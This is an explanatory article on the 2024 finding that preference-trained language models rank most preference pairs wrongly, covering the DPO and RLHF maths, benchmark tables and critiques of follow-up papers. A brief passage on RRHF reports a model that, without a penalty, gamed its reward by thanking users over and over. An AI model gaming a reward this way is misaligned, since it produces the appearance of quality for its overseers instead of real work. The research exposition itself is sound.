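# Do preference learning algorithms learn preference rankings? The 2024 finding by Chen, Malladi, Cho and co-authors

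## What does it mean for a language model to rank responses?

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to people's judgments about which of two responses is better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) reports that most models trained this way rank fewer than 60 percent of the pairs in common datasets correctly, meaning that they give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

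Four of the 2024 paper's authors, Angelica Chen, Lily H. Zhang, Rajesh Ranganath and Kyunghyun Cho, were at New York University. Their co-authors Sadhika Malladi, Xinyi Chen and Qiuyi Zhang were at Princeton and Google DeepMind. The *People* page of NYU's Center for Data Science lists Angelica Chen as a doctoral student advised by Cho and Sam Bowman, and Lily Zhang and Ranganath give the Center as their affiliation in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). The seven authors released the 2024 paper in May and presented it at two workshops of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment and Theoretical Foundations of Foundation Models. It then appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

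### The probability of a whole response

Here, a language model ranks one response above another if it is more likely to generate the first. Researchers determine the ranking by computing the probability the model assigns to each response, not by asking it which is better.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Researchers can also run the model over a finished text, whoever wrote it, and read off the probability of each token in turn. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response:

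p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. For a response of ordinary length the product is tiny, so researchers use its natural logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum. A log-probability of -40 corresponds to about four chances in a billion billion. Log-probabilities are never positive, and the more probable of two responses has the one closer to zero.

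Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer responses tend to be less probable regardless of quality. One remedy is to compare the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the same ranking as dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. This length normalization can change which response ranks higher. If a 40-token response has log-probability -60 and a 20-token response has -40, the shorter one is more probable as a whole, but the longer one ranks higher after normalization because it averages -1.5 per token against -2. Chen and colleagues report results with and without length normalization.

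### From preference pairs to a training objective

Preference learning algorithms train on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" (preferred) and the other "rejected". Usually a person labels the responses, but some datasets use a stronger language model or the votes of forum users instead.

To turn such choices into numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

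P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward advantage of 1 gives about 0.73. The model also restricts how preferences across different pairs can relate. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.7, the model requires them to prefer A to C with probability about 0.778. Real annotators may prefer A to C at a different rate.

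Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. The language model then generates responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so as to increase the average of

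r(response) − β × log [p(response) / p_ref(response)]

The second term is a penalty for departing from the reference model, the model from which preference training starts. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The setting β determines the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

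The penalty helps prevent a model from earning high rewards with meaningless text. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on its own fresh samples without the penalty. The average reward climbed quickly, but the model began to produce friendly, meaningless replies that thanked the user over and over. With a small penalty restored, the reward rose less and the text stayed fluent.

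Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model and without generating any text during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

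r(response) = β × log [p(response) / p_ref(response)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but that difference. What remains, β × log [p/p_ref], is the implicit reward: a score that comes from the language model itself. Putting it into the reward model's loss produces the DPO loss:

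loss = −log σ( β × log [p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)] − β × log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)] )

This form groups the four probabilities by response. Chen and colleagues group them by model:

loss = −log σ( β × ( log [p(chosen) / p(rejected)] + c ) ), where c = log [p_ref(rejected) / p_ref(chosen)]

The logarithm inside the brackets is the trained model's log-ratio, which is positive when the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. The constant c is the reference log-ratio, which is positive when the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. The loss depends on the sum of the two, and training can change the trained model's log-ratio but not c. Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the two terms cancel and every pair has a loss of −log σ(0), or 0.693, whether or not the model ranks it correctly.

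### A pair that improves and stays wrong

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of -60 and the rejected one -40. Then c is 20, and the rejected response is about 485 million times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model. Whole-response probabilities routinely differ by this much. Now suppose that after some DPO training with β set to 0.1, the chosen response has risen to -55 and the rejected one has fallen to -45.

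| | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | -60 | -55 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | -40 | -45 |
| Log-ratio, chosen over rejected | -20 | -10 |
| Implicit reward, chosen minus rejected | 0 | 1.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| More probable response | rejected | rejected |

The implicit reward is 0.1 × (−55 + 60), or 0.5, for the chosen response and 0.1 × (−45 + 40), or −0.5, for the rejected one. The difference of 1.0 favors the chosen response, and the loss has fallen by more than half. But the model still ranks the pair wrongly, because the rejected response is about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one.

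The loss also doesn't require the chosen response to become more probable. If its log-probability had fallen from -60 to -62 while the rejected response's fell from -40 to -52, the log-ratio would again be -10 and the loss again 0.313.

### Ranking accuracy, reward accuracy and win rate

Three measures of preference training have similar names but measure different things, as the running pair shows. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. By this measure, the model gets the running pair wrong both before and after training.

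Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. In RLHF the reward comes from the reward model, while in DPO it is the implicit reward, which compares each response's probability with its starting probability. The trained model gets the running pair right on this measure. A developer who watches reward accuracy during a DPO run could see it climb while the order of the underlying probabilities hardly changes. Terminology varies in the literature. Yuan and colleagues report a "reward model accuracy" for their language models, but they score responses by length-normalized log-probability, so it is a ranking accuracy in the sense used here.

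Win rate, by contrast, measures responses the model writes itself. A judge, human or automatic, compares them with a baseline's responses. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) counted how often an automatic judge preferred a model's summaries of Reddit posts to reference summaries. Their model scored about 45 percent before preference training and about 86 percent after the most successful version of it. The judge was the same ranking model that had ordered the training pairs, which inflates the result, but human raters also favored the preference-trained model. Shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, they picked its summary as the best 73 percent of the time.

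Win rate is an on-policy measure, meaning that researchers compute it on text the model itself generates. Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy are usually off-policy, meaning that researchers compute them on a fixed set of responses from elsewhere. The difference matters because a model may be very unlikely to write either response in a given pair. The trained model in the example gives the two responses log-probabilities of -55 and -45, so it would almost never produce either. This is Zhang and Ranganath's main objection to the off-policy measures. They prove that only a form of win rate reflects both what people prefer and how often the model produces each response.

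Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy because it is the natural test of a belief about how preference training works. They do not propose it as a measure of a model's quality. As they note, one could maximize it by training a strong classifier on the preference data, and such a model might still write poor text.

### Why researchers expected the right order

The belief was that preference training makes preferred outputs more probable than dispreferred ones. It had good grounds, since some methods set out to do exactly that. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), the method that Zhao and colleagues adapted to human feedback, uses the ranking loss

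max(0, δ − log p(chosen) + log p(rejected))

with a margin δ, which they set to 1. There is no reference log-ratio in this expression. For the running pair it equals 21 at the start and 11 after training, and it reaches zero only once the chosen response leads by the full margin. A second term in the objective, which raises the probability of a target summary, keeps the model near its starting point. It can pull against the ranking term, so the method does not guarantee a correct order, but a wrong order always carries a cost of at least δ.

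RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) works similarly on length-normalized log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues aim to let the model "give larger probabilities for better responses". Their loss has no margin, so it is zero once the responses are in the right order.

They also tested whether it worked, which gave an early measurement of the problem. On a test set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, gave the better response the higher per-token probability in 45.13 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. After RLHF with PPO the figure was 46.03 percent, practically unchanged. After RRHF it was 61.75 percent. The separate reward model whose scores RRHF had learned from reached 68.49 percent on the same test, so RRHF closed much of the gap between Alpaca and the reward model, while PPO closed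 almost none of it. The comparison covered only one model and one dataset, and it was a minor part of the paper.

For DPO, the expectation came from the method's own description. Rafailov and colleagues explained that the training update raises the "relative log probability" of preferred over dispreferred responses. This is correct, and it happens in the running pair, where the log-ratio rises from -20 to -10. But at -10 the dispreferred response is still more likely, because a log-ratio that starts at -20 has to gain 20 before the order reverses. Raising the relative log probability does not guarantee a gain that large.

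The expectation is sound for pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. If the two starting values are swapped, so that the chosen response begins at -40 and the rejected one at -60, any relative rise in the chosen response widens its existing lead. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is at most 0.6, the trained model also ranks it correctly. The proof doesn't cover pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly, so the case for expecting high ranking accuracy from DPO depends heavily on how many of those there are.

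## How well do trained models rank responses, and how well could they?

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on open models, whose weights anyone can download and use to compute the probability of any text. Their tables list 14 models of up to about 7 billion parameters, although they write 16 in the accompanying text. Ten had no preference training, among them GPT-2 from 2019 and the pretrained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Of the other four, Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with DPO, and Llama 2 Chat and the instruction-tuned Gemma were trained with RLHF. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets.

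HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains pairs of chatbot replies that crowdworkers compared. On its test set, each preference-trained model scores almost the same as the version before it.

| Model and method | Length-normalized, before | Length-normalized, after | Whole response, before | Whole response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, DPO | 51.8% | 51.4% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
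| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 49.5% | 50.9% | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 52.1% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 7B, RLHF | 51.9% | 52.5% | 46.5% | 46.7% |

For Llama 2 and Gemma, the "before" column is the pretrained model, so the change also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. With 1,000 examples, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and none of the 14 models differs from chance by more than that on the length-normalized measure. On whole responses, all 14 do slightly worse than chance.

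### Behind the 60 percent headline

The "below 60 percent" figure covers datasets that differ widely in difficulty and in what counts as a correct answer.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Chance | Length-normalized, 14 models | Whole response, 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | Crowdworkers | 50% | 49.5–52.9% | 45.5–46.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | Reddit votes | 50% | 40.6–45.3% | 23.1–24.8% |
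| Alpaca Farm, validation, without ties | Several human raters per pair | 50% | 49.8–55.6% | 39.1–42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic data | 50% | 56.6–95.1% | 65.9–79.6% |
| StackExchange | Votes and accepted answers | Varies | 28.3–33.2% | 12.7–22.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 4.2% | 2.1–3.5% | 1.2–1.8% |

The Synthetic Instruct GPT-J dataset is the clear exception to the headline finding. Zephyr reaches 95.1 percent on it after DPO, up from 94.3 percent before, and GPT-2 scores 81.5 percent, so preference training contributes little to the high accuracy. On the length-normalized measure, the instruction-tuned Gemma scores 56.6 percent, far below the pretrained version's 93.1 percent.

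The very low UltraFeedback figures come from a stricter test. Each prompt in that dataset has four responses, and a model gets credit only if it puts all four in the right order. There are 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds about 4 percent of the time. A model that swaps two neighboring responses ranks five of the six pairs correctly but gets no credit. Every model still falls below chance, including Zephyr, whose developers used this dataset for DPO. The StackExchange test also requires the exact order when a question has more than two answers, so chance there depends on the number of answers per question.

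Across most of the table, accuracy varies far more by dataset than by model. On Stanford Human Preferences, Llama 2 Chat's length-normalized accuracy is 43.9 percent on the test split and 60.0 percent on the training split. Nearly all the other models, including GPT-2, show a similar gap, so preference training cannot be the cause.

### The length of the responses

Length probably explains much of the shortfall in whole-response accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the preferred response is usually the longer one, and longer responses tend to have much lower total probabilities. Suppose a model assigns an average log-probability of -1.5 per token to both responses in a pair, and the chosen one has 20 more tokens. Its total log-probability is then lower by 30, making it about ten trillion times less probable. If the rejected response has 100 tokens, the chosen one would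 need an average above -1.25 per token to be more probable.

In such pairs, whole-response ranking accuracy depends mostly on which response is shorter. This would explain why GPT-2 and models many times its size score within about one percentage point of each other on HH-RLHF.

Length normalization removes this handicap, but Chen and colleagues doubt that the result means much in practice. There is no established way to sample text from length-normalized probabilities, so a model could rank a pair correctly after normalization and still be far more likely to write the rejected response.

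Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue for length normalization on the grounds that the average log-probability per token is close to the quantity that guides generation. They note that this average is commonly used to rank candidates in beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial responses and extends the best. The argument is weaker for ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time and doesn't correct for length. They also found evidence that length can distort training. Their method, SimPO, trains directly on length-normalized log-probabilities. When they removed the normalization, the model began to produce long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 21.5 to 11.9 percent in one setting. This is a good reason to normalize a training objective, but it doesn't show which measure better describes a finished model.

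DPO also does poorly when responses are ranked by average log-probability. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that it ranked only about 50 percent of the training pairs correctly by this measure. Even among the pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward, almost half were in the wrong order by average log-probability.

Another check uses pairs in which length does not count against the chosen response. In *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, the chosen responses are similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter. *RewardBench* scored 14 DPO models of up to 72 billion parameters with and without the reference model. The score without it is in effect a ranking accuracy, because it depends only on which response has the higher probability under the trained model.

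These scores range from about 60 to 67 percent, against 70 to 82 percent for the same models' implicit rewards. The models do beat chance here, which supports the view that length accounts for part of the earlier result. Larger size does not close the gap with implicit rewards. The Qwen1.5 chat models score 66.8 percent at 7 billion parameters, 65.3 at 14 billion and 64.1 at 72 billion. Scores are lower on *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests reward models on subtle differences in content and on style. Four DPO models built on the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 score between 45 and 54 percent without the reference model and between 58 and 62 percent with it.

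### Newer models

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a different kind of test on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The researchers trained both on 1,000 pairs that favored harmful advice about medicine or finance, then counted how often each model gave a harmful response a higher length-normalized probability than a harmless one.

Before this training, Llama ranked the harmless response higher in 53 to 87 percent of pairs, depending on the topic. DPO on the medical pairs raised the share of medical questions on which Llama ranked the harmful response higher from 16 to 69 percent, but a reward model built from the same Llama model and trained on the same pairs reached 99 percent. Qwen3 was more resistant, and no trained version of it ranked the harmful response higher in more than 49 percent of pairs on any topic.

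Supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought Llama to 57 percent on the medical questions, but when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred responses, ranking accuracy barely rose. A plausible reason for the difference is that the harmful and harmless responses differ in a consistent way that a model can learn from examples, while preferences in a general chat dataset depend on many different qualities. The 2026 figures don't show how newer models would score on HH-RLHF and the other five datasets.

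### The ranking of a perfectly trained model

Even a perfect solution to the RLHF or DPO objective may keep some of the reference model's wrong rankings, because both objectives also tie the trained model to the reference model. Low ranking accuracy therefore does not by itself mean that training has failed. Chen and colleagues worked out which wrong rankings a perfect solution would keep.

The derivation starts from p\*, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The rescaling factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one divides the probability of the chosen response by that of the rejected one:

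p\*(chosen) / p\*(rejected) = [p_ref(chosen) / p_ref(rejected)] × exp( [r(chosen) − r(rejected)] / β )

Let α be the share of all raters who would prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, α equals σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which rearranges to

exp( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) = α / (1 − α)

Substituting this into the previous line gives the ideal odds:

p\*(chosen) / p\*(rejected) = [p_ref(chosen) / p_ref(rejected)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

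DPO leads to the same formula if the training data contain the true proportions. Its loss on a pair is then a weighted average, with weight α on the case where raters prefer the chosen response and 1 − α on the opposite case. The average is lowest when σ of the difference in implicit reward equals α.

In logarithms, with c as the reference log-ratio, the formula becomes

ideal log-ratio = −c + (1/β) × log [α / (1 − α)]

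The perfect model ranks the pair correctly when this number is positive, which happens when α is greater than σ(βc). A dataset's idealized ranking accuracy is the share of its pairs that meet this condition.

In the running example, c is 20 and β is 0.1, so perfect training ranks the pair correctly only if more than 88 percent of raters prefer the chosen response. If three out of four prefer it, the votes add 11 to the log-ratio, which rises from -20 to -9, and the pair stays in the wrong order. If the raters are unanimous, α is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so Chen and colleagues use a value of about 0.999 instead. The votes then add 69, which brings the log-ratio to +49.

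The setting β has a very large influence on the result:

| β | Added to the log-ratio at α = 0.75 | Added at α = 0.999 | Running pair in the right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 691 | Yes, in both cases |
| 0.1 | 11 | 69 | Only at α = 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.4 | No |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.69 | No |

### The alignment gap

Chen and colleagues compared this ideal with real models on the Alpaca Farm validation set, in which four people rated each pair. The comparison requires several votes per pair, and most preference datasets record only one label or an aggregate. They computed the idealized accuracy for all five values of β in the table above because developers often do not disclose which value they used. They call the difference between the idealized and the observed accuracy the alignment gap, and they use the median of the five results as the idealized accuracy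 when measuring it.

| Model | Measure | Observed | Idealized (min. / median / max.) | Gap to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | Length-normalized | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 44 points |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | Length-normalized | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 points |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | Length-normalized | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 19 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Length-normalized | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 points |
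| Zephyr 7B DPO | Whole response | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 57 points |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | Whole response | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 57 points |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | Whole response | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 53 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Whole response | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 59 points |

The paper's gaps range from 19 points, for Gemma's length-normalized result, to 59 points, for Llama 2 Chat's whole-response result. Gemma's 19 is an outlier, since the other seven gaps are all at least 44 points.

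### Problems with the comparison

The observed accuracies are simple counts. The idealized ones depend on several approximations, and some of them are difficult to reconcile with the formula.

Every untied pair has an α above 0.5, so lowering β can only raise the idealized accuracy. The minimum in each row must therefore belong to β = 10 and the median to β = 1. At β = 10, a unanimous vote only doubles the odds in favor of the chosen response, so perfect training would correct a wrong ranking only if the rejected response started out less than twice as probable as the chosen one.

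Before DPO, the fine-tuned Zephyr model ranks 41.5 percent of the Alpaca Farm pairs correctly on whole responses. For the ideal to reach 90 percent, almost half of all pairs would have to fall within that factor of two. This is implausible for responses of ordinary length, since a single unlikely token can change the probability by more than a factor of two. The median has a similar problem, because at β = 1 even a unanimous vote can overcome a factor of only about 1,000.

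High idealized accuracies are much easier to believe at β = 0.1 or 0.01, but Chen and colleagues do not give separate results for each value. When they repeat the comparison in their appendix with tied pairs included, the observed accuracies fall to between 35 and 42 percent, but every idealized figure stays the same. This suggests that the idealized figures in the two tables do not cover the pairs that the captions describe.

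The length-normalized ideal is at best a rough guide to how a model that perfectly optimized the RLHF or DPO objective would rank responses. The derivation works because the rescaling factor cancels, and it no longer cancels once each log-probability is divided by a different number of tokens.

Four votes also give a poor estimate of the true proportion. If 75 percent of all people prefer a response, four random raters will all choose it about 32 percent of the time. The formula then uses 0.999 in place of 0.75 and overstates how strongly perfect training would favor the response. The choice of 0.999 is also arbitrary. At β = 0.1 it adds 69 to the log-ratio, whereas 0.99 would add 46 and 0.999999 would add 138.

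The Bradley-Terry assumption is probably a smaller concern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if real preferences do not fit the model, training finds the closest approximation that does, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Even a perfect optimizer would then miss the true α on some pairs. This can happen only when comparisons for the same prompt overlap, as they can among the four responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback. If each prompt has just one pair, a difference in reward can always match α exactly.

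The most important limitation is that the formula describes a model trained on the test pairs, and nothing indicates that these four models trained on the Alpaca Farm pairs. According to *RewardBench*, the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 used UltraFeedback for DPO. The alignment gap could therefore reflect a failure to fit the training pairs, a failure to generalize to new ones, or both. Meng and colleagues' DPO model ranked only about half of its own UltraFeedback training pairs correctly, which a failure to generalize cannot explain.

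## Why does DPO leave most wrong rankings in place?

In their own training runs, Chen and colleagues found that DPO leaves most wrong rankings in place, even on the pairs it trains on. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B (an open research model) and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each. Every run started with supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO. They searched for the best β between 0.01 and 10 for the two smaller models and fixed it at 0.1 for Llama 2.

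They then drew 1,000 training pairs at random and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run shown in the main text, the loss fell steadily and the implicit reward margin (the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's) rose steadily, except on pairs that went from right to wrong. But when the loss on separate validation pairs was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly.

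The gain in ranking accuracy is therefore small. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6 percent of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly on whole responses. If the fine-tuned version is similar, it ranks about 53 percent incorrectly before DPO, and correcting a tenth of those adds at most about five percentage points.

Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss after one epoch, a single pass through the data. The researchers continued training to five epochs and found that ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had begun to rise. So DPO can reverse wrong rankings, but a developer who stops training when validation loss is lowest will see few reversals. The Llama 2 runs lasted only one epoch because computing power was limited, so they don't test whether Llama 2 improves late in the same way. All nine runs used a single dataset.

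### The loss at which a ranking becomes correct

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about the loss on a single pair. With L for the trained model's log-ratio and c, as before, for the reference log-ratio, the DPO loss is −log σ(β × (L + c)). The model ranks the pair correctly exactly when L is at least zero, and the loss falls as L rises. Setting L to zero gives the threshold:

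the ranking is correct if and only if loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, but the threshold depends on the reference model. At β = 0.1 it takes these values:

| Reference log-ratio c | Reference model's ranking | Margin at the threshold | Loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| -20 | Correct | -2 | 2.127 |
| 0 | Tied | 0 | 0.693 |
| 20 (the running pair) | Wrong | 2 | 0.127 |
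| 50 | Wrong | 5 | 0.0067 |

A pair with c = -20 stays in the right order even if its loss triples. In the running example, the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.313, but it would have to fall to 0.127 for the pair to be ranked correctly. This is why a low average loss is a poor guide to ranking accuracy. When the researchers plotted 1,000 training pairs at the best checkpoint of each run, the correctly ranked pairs were mostly ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

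The threshold also shows why even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order. If three out of four raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal model's loss on the chosen label is −log 0.75, or 0.288, well above the 0.127 threshold for the running pair.

The theorem extends to variants of DPO. Chen and colleagues work through identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

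loss = ( L + c − 1/(2τ) )²

The setting τ plays a role similar to β. This loss is zero when the log-ratio has risen by exactly 1/(2τ) from its starting value, and this target rise is the same for every pair. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair in the running example would move from -20 to -15 and stop there, because the loss would be zero even though the order was still wrong. τ would have to be below 0.025 for this pair to be ranked correctly at zero loss. The researchers suggest varying the target from pair to pair instead.

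### Hard and easy pairs

Because c depends only on the reference model, anyone can compute it before training and find the pairs that DPO is unlikely to correct. The largest value among the examples that Chen and colleagues print is 457.6, for the fine-tuned Pythia model. In that conversation, the user says they will check a VPN service on a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph about comparing VPN providers, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model assigns the short reply about 10^199 times the probability of the long one. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10^-20 before the model ranked the chosen response higher.

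Instead, the loss on this pair rose from 0.693 to an average of 3.05 over the three seeds at the best checkpoint. That corresponds to a margin of about -3, so training had made the chosen response less probable relative to the rejected one. The other two hard examples, with c above 400, also ended above their starting loss, at 2.2 and 0.95. The theorem explains why such pairs stay misranked when their loss falls, but not why their loss rises. Length may be part of the reason. At β = 0.1, a margin of -3 means that the log-ratio has fallen by 30, and a drop of 0.2 per token across a 150-token response would produce that fall.

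Easy pairs have a strongly negative c and start out in the right order. Chen and colleagues observe that hard pairs are much longer and that the chosen response is more clearly the better one in easy pairs. Some of the printed values are hard to believe. The easiest example has c = -675.9, and its rejected response, "What is a twice-baked potato?", is about ten tokens long. Its log-probability would have to average below -67 per token, whereas choosing tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about -11 per token. Either the printed text is incomplete or the calculation included something else.

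Three further examples have a c between 0.26 and 0.45, so a small improvement should reverse their rankings. Two ended with losses of 0.19 and 0.16, well below the reversal threshold of about 0.67 at β = 0.1. The third example's loss rose to 0.86. Its user wants to damage a piano, and its label is questionable because the chosen response is close to nonsense while the rejected one warns about injury.

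### How the gradient weakens

The theorem restates the definition of the loss and holds for any model, however it was trained, so it does not by itself show that wrong rankings are hard to correct. The tiny thresholds also make correction look harder than it is, because the loss flattens as the margin grows. Raising the margin from 2 to 5 cuts the loss about twentyfold, from 0.127 to 0.0067. Lowering β to 0.01 would raise the running pair's threshold to 0.598, but the log-ratio would still have to rise by 20.

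Whether that rise is hard to achieve depends on the gradient, which determines how strongly each pair influences a training step. For DPO, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio is

−β × σ(−margin)

The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. The margin is zero at the start of training whatever c is, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. A pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by a factor of a billion starts with the same weight as one it ranks correctly. As the margin grows, the weight shrinks, even if the order is still wrong. In the running pair, the weight is 0.27 after the training described earlier, when the margin is 1, and 0.12 when the order changes. For a pair with c = 50, the weight has fallen to 0.0067 by the time its order changes.

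If each pair's log-ratio could move independently, at a speed proportional to its weight, the training needed to reach a margin m would be proportional to m + exp(m) − 1.

| Pair, at β = 0.1 | Rise needed in the log-ratio | Relative training needed with DPO | The same without the reference term |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 20 | 20 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| c = 50 | 50 | 152 | 6.0 |

The second pair has to move two and a half times as far but needs 18 times as much training. Without the reference term, a wrongly ranked pair's weight would stay above one half until the order changed. These numbers show that the reference term can turn a moderate ranking error into one that ordinary training will not correct. They are not a forecast, because real pairs share model parameters and affect one another.

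The shrinking weight is useful when raters disagree. If the data contain both labels in their true proportions, the two labels push the log-ratio in opposite directions and balance at the ideal odds. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no opposing push, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. In principle, DPO would then correct every ranking the model can correct, but developers stop training long before that to avoid overfitting.

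### Does a wrong ranking break the link to RLHF?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues give a more radical explanation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026). They argue that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair in the data correctly. Otherwise, they say, DPO optimizes for an advantage over the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences.

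The "only if" does not hold for the setting in which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. The derivation of the ideal odds requires labels in their true proportions and a model flexible enough to match them, but places no condition on the resulting order. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra works whichever order results. Their proof of the "only if" raises one pair's log-ratio above the RLHF optimum and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the proof includes only the label that favors the chosen response, and on that label the loss always falls as the log-ratio rises, so the same argument would rule out equivalence even where their condition is met.

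In the running pair, three out of four raters prefer the chosen response. The loss averaged over both labels is 0.562 at the ideal log-ratio of -9, and raising the log-ratio to zero, where the order becomes correct, increases it to 0.627. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum here, and it ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

With only one label per pair, DPO's optimum is an unlimited margin in favor of the chosen response, which is a correct ranking. The two objectives differ in this case, but not in the direction the paper's warning suggests. The wrong order persists because training stops before reaching the optimum and the gradient weakens along the way, as Yang and colleagues also argue.

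They also measured how often their condition fails. On a dataset of responses generated by Llama 3 8B Instruct, it failed for 45.5 percent of pairs at β = 0.1. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.2. That correction implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 50.5 percent of people prefer the chosen response. The reward scores are probably not on the scale that the formula requires. But even a three-to-one preference would add only 11 to the log-ratio, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 46.7.

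A stronger objection to the equivalence between DPO and RLHF is that it can fail when the model cannot express the true reward through its own probabilities. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider this the normal case, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. They prove that DPO recovers the RLHF solution whenever the model can express the true reward and the labels are drawn from the true preferences, without adding any condition about rankings.

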